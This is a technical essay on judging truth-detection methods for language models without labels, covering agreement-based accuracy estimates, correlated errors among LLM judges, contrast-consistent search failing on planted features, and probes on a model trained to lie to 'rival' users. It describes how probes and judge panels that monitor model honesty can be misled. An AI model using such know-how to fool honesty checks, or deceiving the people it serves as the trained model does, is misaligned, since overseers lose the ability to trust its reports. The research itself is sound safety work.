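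Adding a third method makes the number of measurements equal the number of unknowns. Three methods can produce eight combinations of verdicts, which provide seven measurements, and the seven unknowns are the base rate and six error rates. This match also depends on conditional independence. Without it, we would need seven frequencies to describe the verdicts on true statements and another seven for false ones, which makes 15 unknowns with the base rate.

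Even when the numbers match, two solutions remain, the correct one and the same one with "true" and "false" swapped throughout. The swap turns a base rate of 30% into 70% and a method that is right 90% of the time into one that is wrong 90% of the time, but all eight frequencies stay the same. Corrada-Emmanuel (2023) proves in *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* that three independent methods leave exactly these two candidates. Choosing between them takes outside knowledge, such as a rough idea of the base rate or confidence that the methods are better than chance. CCS has the same ambiguity about which end of its direction means "true".

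*Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) extends the result to questions with more than two answers and to methods that output scores. It doesn't assume that the new questions resemble the ones the methods were trained on, which makes it well suited to questions people can't answer. Three conditionally independent sources of evidence are enough to recover the error, up to a relabelling of the answers. But the number of questions required rises steeply if one answer is rare or if the methods' outputs barely depend on the answer. Steinhardt and Liang note that exact recovery is impossible with only two sources.

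Using two sets of questions can also provide as many measurements as unknowns. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data: A Probabilistic Logic Approach* (2017) describes such a method from the literature on medical tests, which applies the same tests to several populations. Suppose two methods judge logs from two companies, one of which has many more suspicious logs than the other. Each company provides three measurements, so there are six measurements for six unknowns: two base rates and four error rates. The error rates must be the same at both companies, though, and they won't be if the attackers at one company are subtler.

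Two methods and a single set of questions can still give a bound. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001), in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, studied pairs of rules that classify a phrase, where one rule uses only the phrase itself and the other only the words around it. They assumed that the phrase and its surroundings are independent once we know the phrase's type. Any information that the two rules share must then come from the type, so rules that agree closely must carry a lot of information about it. Suppose that whenever one rule outputs a given label, the other disagrees a fraction $d$ of the time. With enough data, the second rule's error rate on that label is at most

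$$\frac{d}{1-2d}$$

For $d = 0.05$ this is about 5.6%. A few labelled examples are then enough to tell which label is which. If we could apply this bound to 950 matching verdicts on 1,000 logs, the argument from agreement would be very strong. But Dasgupta and colleagues call the independence assumption "at best only approximately true in practice", and their two rules at least used different words as input, which a probe and a written answer do not.

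### Recovering three accuracies from three agreement rates

The calculation for three methods is simple if each method is equally accurate on true and false statements, since the base rate then drops out. Let $a_i$ be the accuracy of method $i$ and $A_{ij}$ the agreement rate of methods $i$ and $j$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their errors are independent,

$$A_{ij} = a_i a_j + (1-a_i)(1-a_j)$$

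Doubling both sides and subtracting one gives

$$2A_{ij} - 1 = (2a_i - 1)(2a_j - 1)$$

The quantity $2a_i - 1$ is a method's edge over guessing. It is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a perfect method. The equation means that the edges of two methods multiply to give their agreement, measured on the same scale. With three methods there are three such equations, and we can solve them for each edge:

$$2a_1 - 1 = \sqrt{\frac{(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{13}-1)}{2A_{23}-1}}$$

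Suppose a supervised probe agrees with CCS on 74% of questions and with the model's own answers on 66%, while CCS agrees with the model's answers on 62%. On the new scale the rates are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The probe's edge is the square root of 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24, which is 0.8, so its accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for CCS and 70% for the model's answers, all without labels. The square root also has a negative solution, in which the accuracies are 10%, 20% and 30%. Choosing the positive one assumes that the methods beat chance.

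Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, derived an equivalent formula and then tried to account for classifiers whose errors aren't independent, as is usually the case. They worked partly with NELL, a system that uses several classifiers to sort noun phrases into categories such as "city". One classifier uses the spelling (a name ending in "burgh" may be a city) and another uses nearby words such as "mayor of". They treated the rate at which each subset of classifiers errs together as a further unknown. For three classifiers, this gives seven unknown error rates but only four agreement rates, one for each pair and one for all three. They chose the solution with the least dependence among the errors, and their estimates came within a few percentage points of the true accuracies on two real datasets. Platanios, Dubey and Mitchell (2016), in *Estimating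 Accuracy from Unlabeled Data: A Bayesian Approach*, report similar precision for a probabilistic version.

Corrada-Emmanuel disputes the formula for independent errors, arguing that it factorises terms that cannot be factorised. The formula can fail when methods make more errors on one kind of statement than on the other. Suppose half the statements are true, and two methods are each wrong on 40% of the true statements and never wrong on the false ones. Each has an overall error rate of 20%, so the formula gives a joint error rate of 4%. But even if their errors are independent given whether a statement is true, both are wrong on 16% of the true statements, which is 8% of all statements. The eight-combination version avoids this mistake because it gives each method separate error rates for true and false statements.

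### What shared errors do to the estimates

The probe and CCS could plausibly share errors because both use the model's activations. In this example, both have a true accuracy of 80%, and the model's own answers are 70% accurate, with errors independent of those of the other two methods. If the errors of the probe and CCS have a covariance of 0.1, the two agree on 88% of questions, instead of the 68% expected if their errors were independent. Each agrees with the model's answers on 62%.

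| Method | True accuracy | Estimate from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised probe | 80% | 94% |
| CCS | 80% | 94% |
| The model's own answers | 70% | 64% |

The formula overrates the two methods that share errors and underrates the only independent one. Someone using these estimates to choose methods would probably drop the model's answers and keep two methods that mostly repeat each other.

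One can't detect this from the three agreement rates, because three independent methods with accuracies of 94%, 94% and 64% would produce exactly the same rates. Choosing the solution with the least dependence, as Platanios and colleagues do, leads to the same wrong answer, since a solution with no dependence fits perfectly. *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2021) analyses the same three-method formula and proves that dependence the formula leaves out causes a bias that remains however many unlabelled examples one collects.

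A fourth method can expose the problem. If all four methods have independent errors, then however they are split into two pairs, multiplying the two pairs' agreement rates gives the same result, on the scale where guessing is 0. Suppose the fourth method is 75% accurate and its errors are independent of the others'. Pairing the probe with CCS and the model's answers with the fourth method gives 0.76 × 0.2 = 0.152. Pairing the probe with the model's answers and CCS with the fourth method gives 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072. The results differ, so some errors are not independent.

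With more methods, one can correct for some of them being dependent. Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues apply the formula to a method once for every pair of partners and take the median, because the estimates spoiled by a dependent partner tend to be extreme. Their guarantee holds only if there are at least six methods and only a minority of pairs are dependent. They tested the correction on simple rules that use the words in a film review to vote on whether it is positive. They scored the combined votes by F1, which reflects both how many of the positive reviews a classifier finds and how often it is right when it calls a review positive. With 40,000 unlabelled reviews, taking the median raised the score from 64.8 to 68.1 out of 100. With 40,000 labelled reviews the score was 71.8, and with only 120 it was 68.9, slightly higher than the best score from the 40,000 unlabelled reviews.

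*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) instead includes the dependence among language models in its statistical model. This is more realistic, but each dependence allowed for adds another unknown, so the statistical model still needs assumptions about which methods depend on which.

The formula sometimes produces impossible results, which Corrada-Emmanuel proposes using as warnings. *Evaluating LLMs that grade other LLMs*, part of the documentation for NTQR, a software package that does these calculations, gives an example. Three language models judged whether each of 281 worked solutions to arithmetic problems contained a mistake. Their errors were very nearly independent, with no covariance above about 0.012. Even so, the eight-combination method estimated that one model was right on 103.6% of the correct solutions, when the true figure was 97.7%.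 The user can tell from an accuracy above 100% that the errors weren't quite independent. Majority voting never gives such a warning. Here the majority found mistakes in only 45 solutions, although 237 had them, because two of the three models missed around 90% of the mistakes.

Such warnings are useful but unreliable. Estimates of 94%, 94% and 64% are all possible accuracies, so the shared errors in the table would not have triggered a warning. Corrada-Emmanuel also finds that a slight correlation badly distorts the estimates in "blind spots" near the point where a method's verdicts no longer depend on the truth. We can see why from the three-method formula, which divides by the agreement between the other two methods. If one of them barely beats guessing, the formula divides by a number close to zero.

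### How often language models make the same mistakes

Several recent studies have measured shared errors among different language models. The results are discouraging, even though errors should be more independent across models from different companies than across several methods applied to one model.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key and found that this inflated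 the scores of models less accurate than it, because the key contained many of the same mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and the most common answer among 100 human annotators served as the label. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. (The covariance of 0.1 in the example above corresponds to a correlation of 0.625, slightly beyond the top of this range.) For $k$ judges with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number of effective votes is

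$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

This panel of nine models is equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine models gave the same verdict on 319 items, and 29 of those verdicts were wrong. If the errors had been independent, unanimous verdicts would have been right 99.99% of the time instead of 91%. Kohli also tried weighting the votes by accuracy and using the method Dawid and Skene invented for doctors. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

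Some of the errors in Kohli's study may be reasonable disagreements with the annotators, since two-thirds of the items came from the groups on which people disagreed most. That explanation doesn't work as well for *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where the questions had fixed answers. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the votes didn't show which models were right.

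Confidence measures based on agreement have the same weakness. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out that vote entropy, a standard measure of how divided a panel is, equals zero whether the panel is unanimously right or unanimously wrong.

### What the estimated accuracies measure

The most serious problem is that agreement rates can't show whether the methods detect truth or some other property, even when their errors are perfectly independent. The formula recovered accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% from agreement rates of 74%, 66% and 62%. The only fact about truth it used was that the methods' verdicts are independent once we know it. Any other yes-or-no property with this feature would lead to the same equations. If all three methods instead detect whether the word "password" appears in a log, and each makes errors independently, the formula correctly estimates how well they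 detect that word.

The methods' accuracy at identifying suspicious logs then depends on how well the rival feature matches the truth. If the word appears in 75% of suspicious logs and is absent from 75% of innocent ones, each method's margin over guessing halves, and the real accuracies are 70%, 65% and 60%. If the word is unrelated to suspicion, all three methods are guessing. The agreement rates are the same in every case. The four-method check would also pass, since the errors are independent once we know whether the word is present. The bound from Dasgupta and colleagues would apply to errors in detecting "password", because the information the methods share is about that word.

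In Steinhardt and Liang's example, three classifiers may all struggle with the same way of writing the digit 4. The paper shows that the classifiers need only be independent given a finer division of the examples, such as one group for each way of writing each digit. For the logs, there might be four groups: suspicious or innocent, with or without "password". Each method would then have to give more information than a yes or no, because two possible verdicts can't distinguish four groups. The analysis also returns the groups without names, so someone still has to work out which two contain the suspicious logs.

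Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove the most general form of this limit in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*. Without assuming that errors are independent, they show that the verdicts of any number of language models on any number of prompts leave every base rate from 0 to 100% possible. This is because, whatever the base rate, verdicts unrelated to the truth could have exactly the frequencies that we observed. Assuming that true statements get at least as many "true" verdicts as false ones doesn't help, because both could still get equally many.

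What does help is outside evidence about accuracy. Suppose we know that a method flags at least a share $a$ of suspicious logs and clears at least a share $b$ of innocent ones. If it flags a share $w$ of all logs, the true share of suspicious logs $\theta$ must satisfy

$$\frac{w + b - 1}{b} \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; \frac{w}{a}$$

or lie between 0 and 1 where these limits fall outside that range. For a method that flags 30% of logs, with $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.9$, between 22% and 37.5% of the logs are suspicious. The methods' errors can depend on each other in any way at all, and the bounds still hold. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer also found that it pays to record which model gave which verdict. When three models labelled text as toxic or not, using each model's own accuracy made the range about half as wide as using only the number of "toxic" votes. But $a$ and $b$ have to come from logs that somebody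 has checked, and the bounds are only as good as the assumption that the method does equally well on the logs that nobody has.

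## Label-free methods that find the most salient feature

The three methods that all detected the word "password" were a made-up example, but real methods that search activations without labels fail in a similar way. CCS doesn't specify which property of the statements we care about. It looks for a pattern in the activations, and the easiest pattern to find is usually the most salient feature, meaning the one whose direction has the most variation in activations. The method will probably find truth if truth is that feature, but if it's something else, two label-free methods may both find that instead and agree about nearly every statement.

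### What the CCS loss allows

Farquhar and colleagues proved two theorems that undermine the assumption behind CCS, that few features besides truth have opposite values on the two halves of a contrast pair.

The first theorem applies to any yes-or-no property of the questions, however silly. Take whether a question has an even number of letters, and let $h(q_i)$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Now build a probe that gives the "Yes" half of each pair the probability $h(q_i)$ and the "No" half the probability $1-h(q_i)$. Its two losses are

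$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[h - (1 - (1-h))\right]^2 = 0, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \left[\min(h,\, 1-h)\right]^2 = 0$$

The consistency loss is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1, and the confidence loss is zero because one of them is always 0, so no probe could have a lower CCS loss. The probe's final prediction is $h$. "Are cats mammals?" has 14 letters and "Are cats birds?" has 12, so the probe answers "Yes" to both with complete confidence.

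The second theorem starts from any trained probe, whatever its loss, and any other way of sorting the questions. Wherever the probe's verdict differs from the one you want, the construction replaces both of its probabilities $p$ with $1-p$. It leaves the other questions unchanged. A probe that gave "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2 on the cats question now gives them 0.1 and 0.8, which flips its prediction from 0.85 to 0.15. The two probabilities added up to 1.1 before and add up to 0.9 now, so the consistency loss is 0.01 either way. The original confidence loss would change slightly, because it only rewards probabilities near 0. Farquhar and colleagues therefore use a symmetrical version that also rewards probabilities near 1, which stays the same.

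Neither theorem shows that training ever produces such probes. CCS normally uses a linear probe, which couldn't express whether the number of letters is even if the language model has no direction for it in its activations, and it may not have one. The probe that training finds also depends on the model, the prompt, the optimiser and the random starting point. CCS might still usually find truth, but the loss gives no reason to expect this, so it has to be tested by experiment.

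### Planted words and opinions

Farquhar and colleagues used three models: Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5-11B, and T5-FLAN-XXL (T5-11B with extra training in following instructions). In each experiment, they trained CCS from 50 random starting points and compared it with two standard techniques that don't use the logic of negation. The first, principal component analysis (PCA), found the direction along which the differences between the two halves of each pair varied most, and they classified each pair by which side of zero it fell on. The second, k-means, sorted the same differences into two clusters of nearby points. They used logistic regression, fitted to labels, as a ceiling.

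In the first experiment, the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the others. On Chinchilla, all three label-free methods did well with the ordinary prompts, but the added words reduced their accuracy to 50%, which is chance. PCA and k-means now sorted the prompts by the added word, and a substantial number of the 50 CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy. Logistic regression could still recover the sentiment from the activations, so that information hadn't been lost. Someone without labels could easily have seen the three methods agree closely, even though none of them classified sentiment better than chance.

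It isn't obvious how a CCS probe can detect the added word at all, because both halves of a pair end in the same one. A probe that responded to "Banana" alone would give both halves the same probability, and its consistency loss would be high. The probe has to respond to the combination of the word and the answer:

| Added word | Probability for the "positive" half | Probability for the "negative" half | Final prediction |
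|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shed | 0 | 1 | 0 |

This is the probe from the first theorem, with the added word as the property. It can be linear only if the model has a separate direction for the combination of the answer and the added word. In the comments on a discussion post by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, one reader said it would be shocking if models had such directions in general. The reply was that a model may have one because it is useful for later computation, and that normalisation removes the direction for the answer but not the one for the combination. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) derives the effect in the same way and cites later evidence from Sam Marks that models represent such combinations.

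Real datasets rarely contain anything as blatant as "Banana", so the second experiment used an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, then gave her verdict on the review. The researchers chose this verdict at random. The label-free methods mostly predicted Alice's verdict rather than the review's sentiment. One mention of her verdict was enough to produce this result in Chinchilla and T5-11B, while T5-FLAN-XXL required several. Farquhar and colleagues say they don't know whether the probes detect Alice's beliefs. A probe that only checked whether the word in her verdict matched the word at the end of the prompt would produce the same results.

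A subtler experiment did not state Alice's opinion of the passage being classified. The task was to pick the topic of a short passage, and the examples in the prompt showed Alice answering wrongly whenever the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Half of the passages were about companies. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for those passages, though they did well on the rest. PCA and k-means still scored highly on both kinds of passage. In this case, a user could have noticed that something was wrong because the methods disagreed with each other, as did CCS probes that differed only in their starting point.

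The other two models behaved differently. T5-FLAN-XXL did well whether or not Alice was an anti-capitalist. On T5-11B, even with the ordinary prompt, CCS seems to have learned mainly whether a passage was about a company, which wasn't the question.

Farquhar and colleagues also changed the wording of a prompt without adding a rival feature. They asked whether given answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset designed to invite common misconceptions, were true. On Chinchilla, the label-free methods were more accurate when the prompt began by telling the model to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths. Laurito and colleagues found the same with another model, Mistral-7B, and another dataset. The extra instructions raised PCA's accuracy from 66% to 79% and that of CCS from 66% to 73%, while logistic regression stayed at 81%. If these methods detected a fixed body of knowledge,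 such instructions shouldn't matter much. A user without labels also can't tell which prompt works best.

Other results were less clear. In the discussion post, Farquhar and colleagues say they tried to show that CCS finds the mistaken beliefs associated with a political stance. They mostly got inconsistent and inaccurate probes, and they couldn't rule out a bug or a model too weak to notice the pattern. When Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiment with Alice's stated opinion on Mistral-7B, most CCS probes fell to chance accuracy on the review's sentiment, but only a few of them predicted her opinion. Apparently, a rival feature can stop a probe from finding truth even when the probe doesn't find the rival feature either. Probes that fail this inconsistently would be less likely to agree with each other, so comparing them might reveal the failure.

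### Why CCS and PCA agree

Farquhar and colleagues then compared the answers of CCS and PCA question by question. PCA does not explicitly use the negation rule that CCS relies on. From the two methods' observed accuracies, averaged over ten CCS runs, the researchers calculated how often the methods would agree if their errors were independent. In every case CCS and PCA agreed more often than that.

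Farquhar and colleagues took this as a warning for two reasons. First, if a method that ignores negation gives similar results to CCS, the rule about negation probably isn't what makes CCS work. They point out that Scott Emmons had already noticed that PCA was about 97% to 98% as effective as CCS in Burns and colleagues' experiments. Second, they thought that if two methods with such different motivations behave alike, a future method with yet another motivation may well have the same weakness.

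But two methods could agree more than the benchmark predicts even if both worked. The benchmark uses accuracy against human labels, and a language model can be mistaken. Two methods that perfectly detected what a model represents as true would both be marked wrong wherever the model was mistaken. Most of the support for the pessimistic interpretation comes from the tests with planted features, in which the same methods converged on "Banana" and "Shed".

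The agreement is less surprising when we compare what the two methods optimise. Laurito and colleagues explain the connection with a short derivation. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the positions of a pair's "Yes" and "No" activations along some direction. After normalisation both average zero across the dataset, so

$$\text{Var}(X - Y) = E(X^2) + E(Y^2) - 2E(XY)$$

PCA picks the direction that maximizes this variance. The first two terms are large when the positions are far from zero, which is what makes a CCS probe confident. The last term increases the variance when $X$ and $Y$ have opposite signs, which is what makes a CCS probe consistent. PCA therefore favors directions with much the same properties as CCS does, although nobody designed it to. Differences in the reasoning behind two methods are thus poor evidence that they will make different errors.

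The two methods weigh confidence and consistency differently. Suppose that along one direction, each pair has one half at 1 and the other at −1. The variance of the difference between the halves is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. Along another direction, the halves are unrelated and each has a variance of 3, so the variance of the difference is 3 + 3 − 0 = 6. PCA ranks the second direction higher, although the consistency loss penalizes it because the halves aren't opposed.

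Results from Schouten and Bloem suggest that the choice of which token's activation to use can matter a great deal. They compared the methods on Llama-2-7b using the activation at the full stop after the statement instead of the one at the answer.

| Dataset | PCA | Typical CCS probe |
|---|---|---|
| Statements about cities | 51% | 98% |
| Number comparisons | 56% | 92% |
| Amazon reviews | 53% | 93% |
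| Film reviews | 87% | 88% |

The rule about negation therefore seems to affect which feature CCS finds, contrary to what Farquhar and colleagues concluded from their models. On the cities dataset, CCS and PCA must have disagreed about roughly half of the statements. A user without labels would have known that at least one method was failing, but not which. With the activation taken at the answer, both methods scored 99% on that dataset, so how much they agree depends on a choice of token unrelated to the motivation for either method.

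### Politics, toxicity and a professor's opinion

Canavan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to test whether more realistic features cause the same problem, and they included several methods that Farquhar and colleagues had not. In one set of tests, each prompt contained a school mathematics problem with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the researchers used the methods to judge which was better. They made a randomly chosen solution stand out in each prompt. In the sycophancy test, the prompt mentioned that a professor had given the same answer as that solution. In the second test, they added exclamation marks and other punctuation to the solution, and in the third, they rewrote it in the past or future tense.

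The professor's opinion lowered most methods' accuracy by over 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with extra punctuation and within 2 points with the changed tense. The mere presence of an irrelevant feature is evidently not enough to lower these methods' accuracy much. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion had a larger effect because it is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense.

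Another test used statements from PolitiFact, a fact-checking website. Each had one label for whether it was factually correct and another for its political leaning, and the two labels were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's verdicts matched the political labels better than the factual ones, as they should. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, every method's verdicts still matched the political labels better, except those of ensembles built from principal components.

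This result is especially bad for the argument from agreement because the methods were so varied. They included CCS, PCA, asking the model directly, and a supervised probe fitted to labelled number comparisons. If these methods agreed on political statements that nobody had checked, their agreement might mostly reflect politics rather than truth.

Canavan and colleagues found a similar pattern in comments from a news site. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, most methods' verdicts matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. The only exception was bootstrapped prompting, in which the model labels some examples, the researchers put those labels into the next round of prompts, and the model labels the examples again.

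These results don't independently confirm that salience is the cause, because Canavan and colleagues inferred which feature was more salient from which one the methods found. An 8-billion-parameter model may also contain little information about whether a politician's claim is correct. If so, the methods had little to detect in the PolitiFact statements, and they might do better with a model that contains more of this information.

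### Ensembles that vote

Canavan and colleagues also tried using agreement to build a better method. They hoped that when truth isn't the most salient feature, it will at least be among the top few, so a combination of many probes might capture it. Their consensus-weighted ensembles work as follows:

1. Collect 128 or 256 probes, which are either random directions or the leading principal components.
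2. Start the ensemble with one probe, and record its score for every training example.
3. Label the same examples with another probe. If its labels match the ensemble's on more than half of them, add its scores to the total. Otherwise, reverse the signs of its scores first.
4. Repeat this for the remaining probes, and use the total scores as the ensemble's verdicts.

The third step is there because the sign of a label-free probe is arbitrary, and without some rule for choosing it the probes would tend to cancel out. But the rule makes each new probe side with the majority, whatever the majority has detected. Imagine two probes that score political statements. Let $L$ be 1 for a left-wing statement and −1 for a right-wing one, and let $T$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The first probe's score is $3L + T$ and the second's is $-2L + T$. Politics outweighs truth in both, so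 the second probe disagrees with the first about every statement. The rule reverses it to $2L - T$, and the total becomes

$$(3L + T) + (2L - T) = 5L$$

Both probes contained some information about truth, and with the same sign, but the vote removed it and strengthened the political signal.

Random directions are especially prone to this problem because a high-variance feature influences almost all of them. Principal components are uncorrelated with each other, so politics might dominate one and truth another, and their sum would keep some of each. That may be why ensembles of principal components did better than the other methods on factual correctness.

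The ensembles were more robust to some of the rival features, but none was reliable across the tests. Canavan and colleagues tried giving every probe's scores the same variance, so that probes pointing along high-variance directions couldn't dominate the total, but this made the ensembles worse on the sycophancy test. They also tried weighting each probe by how well it sorted labelled number comparisons instead of by consensus. This weighting can favour truth over politics, but only because it uses labels, and only if the same direction works for both arithmetic and political claims.

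### Attempts to repair label-free search

One argument for CCS is that a single CCS probe can classify statements from several quite different datasets. A probe that had picked up a quirk of one dataset, like an added word, could hardly do that. This rules out many rival features, but it is less effective against general ones, such as what most people would say, because these would carry over to a new dataset as easily as truth does. Fabien Roger, whose work Farquhar and colleagues cite, also built several different probes with low CCS loss and high accuracy, so there is no unique truth direction.

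Burns has replied that truth-like features are probably few, so people could list them and identify the one that represents the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, and each of these sets of beliefs could satisfy the same consistency rules as the model's own. They acknowledge in their post that they have no solid empirical evidence for this view. Even if the list were short, people would still need a way to recognise which feature represents the model's knowledge.

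Cluster normalisation, which Laurito and colleagues proposed, is meant to remove the distracting features before the search begins. It averages the activations of the two halves of each pair, which should cancel the difference between true and false and leave whatever the halves share, such as an added word. It then clusters the pairs by these averages and normalises each cluster separately. Within a "Banana" cluster, every "Yes" half has the same combination of word and answer, so subtracting the cluster's average removes it.

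The results on film reviews with Mistral-7B were mostly good:

| Planted feature | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Logistic regression with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random word | PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |

However, when Canavan and colleagues tried the technique on mathematics problems with a professor's opinion, it didn't appreciably improve either CCS or PCA. It also didn't reduce sensitivity to prompt wording. Laurito and colleagues state that the technique cannot distinguish a model's own knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

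Cluster normalisation could even remove the truth feature if the distracting feature is correlated with it. In a cluster where all the claims are true, every "Yes" half is true and every "No" half is false, so subtracting the averages also removes the difference between true and false. Canavan and colleagues found a version of this problem when they trained CCS and PCA only on correct mathematics solutions, which made both significantly worse. Training only on incorrect solutions did no harm, and nobody has fully explained why.

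Schouten and Bloem changed the search itself. They noticed that a direction can look consistent merely because the activations barely vary along it, which keeps every probability close to 0.5. They argue that the search should instead look for relative consistency, meaning that the two halves cancel out despite varying a lot. If $X^+$ and $X^-$ hold the normalised "Yes" and "No" activations and $X$ holds all of them together, the aim is a direction $\theta$ for which

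$$\frac{\lVert \theta^\top (X^+ + X^-) \rVert}{\lVert \theta^\top X \rVert}$$

is small. This turns CCS into an eigenproblem, a standard type of matrix problem with an exact solution, so the result no longer depends on a random starting point. Two versions of the method came within two percentage points of the typical CCS probe on all five datasets where CCS already worked well.

Each solution also comes with an eigenvalue, a number that indicates how strongly the direction contrasts the two halves. Schouten and Bloem found that the datasets on which CCS was unreliable failed to isolate a single contrastive feature. Computing eigenvalues requires no labels, so they could be a useful warning of this problem. But the combination of "Banana" and the answer also reverses perfectly between the two halves, so it would score as well as truth on the new criterion. The eigenvalues can show that there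 are several candidates, but not which one is truth. The method therefore fixes CCS's instability but doesn't answer Farquhar and colleagues' objection.

Internal coherence maximisation (Wen and colleagues, 2025) searches, without using probes, for a set of true-or-false labels for a whole dataset that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. According to Canavan and colleagues, fine-tuning a model on these labels worked as well on ordinary benchmarks as fine-tuning it on the correct ones when the training set was small. In their own tests, Canavan and colleagues instead used bootstrapped prompting, which needs less computation and which earlier work had found to produce labels of similar accuracy. Bootstrapped prompting resisted being misled by toxicity, but on the PolitiFact statements its labels followed politics, as those of most other methods did.

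Stricter coherence requirements exclude random words and most other accidental features of a dataset. But labels for political leaning are also easy to predict from one another, and a political outlook or a character's beliefs can be as free of contradictions as the truth. Farquhar and colleagues estimate about a 70% chance that consistency-based unsupervised methods won't directly help with alignment. They would be more optimistic if someone showed that a model encodes its own knowledge differently from that of the characters it simulates, or found an objective way to tell whether the features a method recovers include the model's own knowledge.

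## Supervised probes and labels that fit more than one concept

A label-free method such as CCS can find a feature that divides statements neatly but may not be truth. Researchers can check this by comparing the method's classifications with those of a supervised probe. They fit the probe to correct answers, so a feature unrelated to those answers, such as a randomly added "Banana", would not have helped it. If CCS and the probe agree on questions that nobody can answer, they are probably not both detecting the added word.

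Labels can rule out a rival feature only if it differs from truth somewhere in the training data. People can label only the questions they can answer, and on those questions truth tends to coincide with other features, such as agreement with textbooks or with what the model would normally output. A probe that detects any of these would do very well on the labelled questions, but people want to use it on questions where these features may no longer match the truth.

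Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models whose output doesn't always match the correct answer. They fine-tuned language models on 12 kinds of question to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it named Bob. In Bob's version of addition, for example, a sum counts as correct if its first digit is one too high. They then fitted probes using only Alice's prompts, where the labels fit "the correct answer" and "what the model will output" equally well.

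In the middle layers, the probes mostly detected the correct answer. The best supervised probe, fitted to Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest, had an average AUROC of 0.79. A probe fitted to Bob's wrong answers scored 0.53, and one fitted to the correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87 on her hard questions, so the best probe recovered about 75% of the gap between those two scores. But in later layers, supervised probes sometimes followed the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues recommend using the earliest layer that works almost as well as the best one, though one can't confirm from Alice's questions alone that a probe from that layer detects truth.

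### The ally-and-rival game

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies this ambiguity in a simple game. The system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the user's message) contains a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user who claims to be either an ally or a rival then asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It replies with one of two letters, using a code that changes on every trial.

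Jayabahu records four labels for each trial. Suppose the secret bit is 1 and the code is L for 0 and K for 1:

| Label | What it records | Ally trial | Rival trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Action | The answer the game prescribes | 1 | 0 |
| Token | Whether the prescribed letter comes first (0) or second (1) in the alphabet | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |
| Emitted | The model's actual answer, translated back into a bit | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

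On ally trials, the truth label and the action label are always the same, so fitting a probe to either one produces the same probe. We therefore can't know from these trials whether the probe detects the secret bit or the prescribed answer. This problem is called aliasing, and it occurs when two candidate properties have identical labels on the fitting data.

On rival trials the two labels are always opposite. The probe's AUROC against truth is the chance that a trial with a secret bit of 1 scores higher than a trial with a secret bit of 0. The action label swaps these two groups, so the AUROC against action is the chance that the trial with a secret bit of 0 scores higher. One or the other must happen (ties count as half), so

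$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{action}} = 1$$

A probe that scores 0.1 as a detector of truth therefore scores 0.9 as a detector of the prescribed answer. Someone who calculated only the first score might conclude that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it, when the probe may have been detecting the prescribed answer all along.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, with rewards until it lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the final layer, probes fitted on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials across three training runs. Probes fitted on a mixture of ally and rival trials, with the secret bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the activations still encoded the secret bit.

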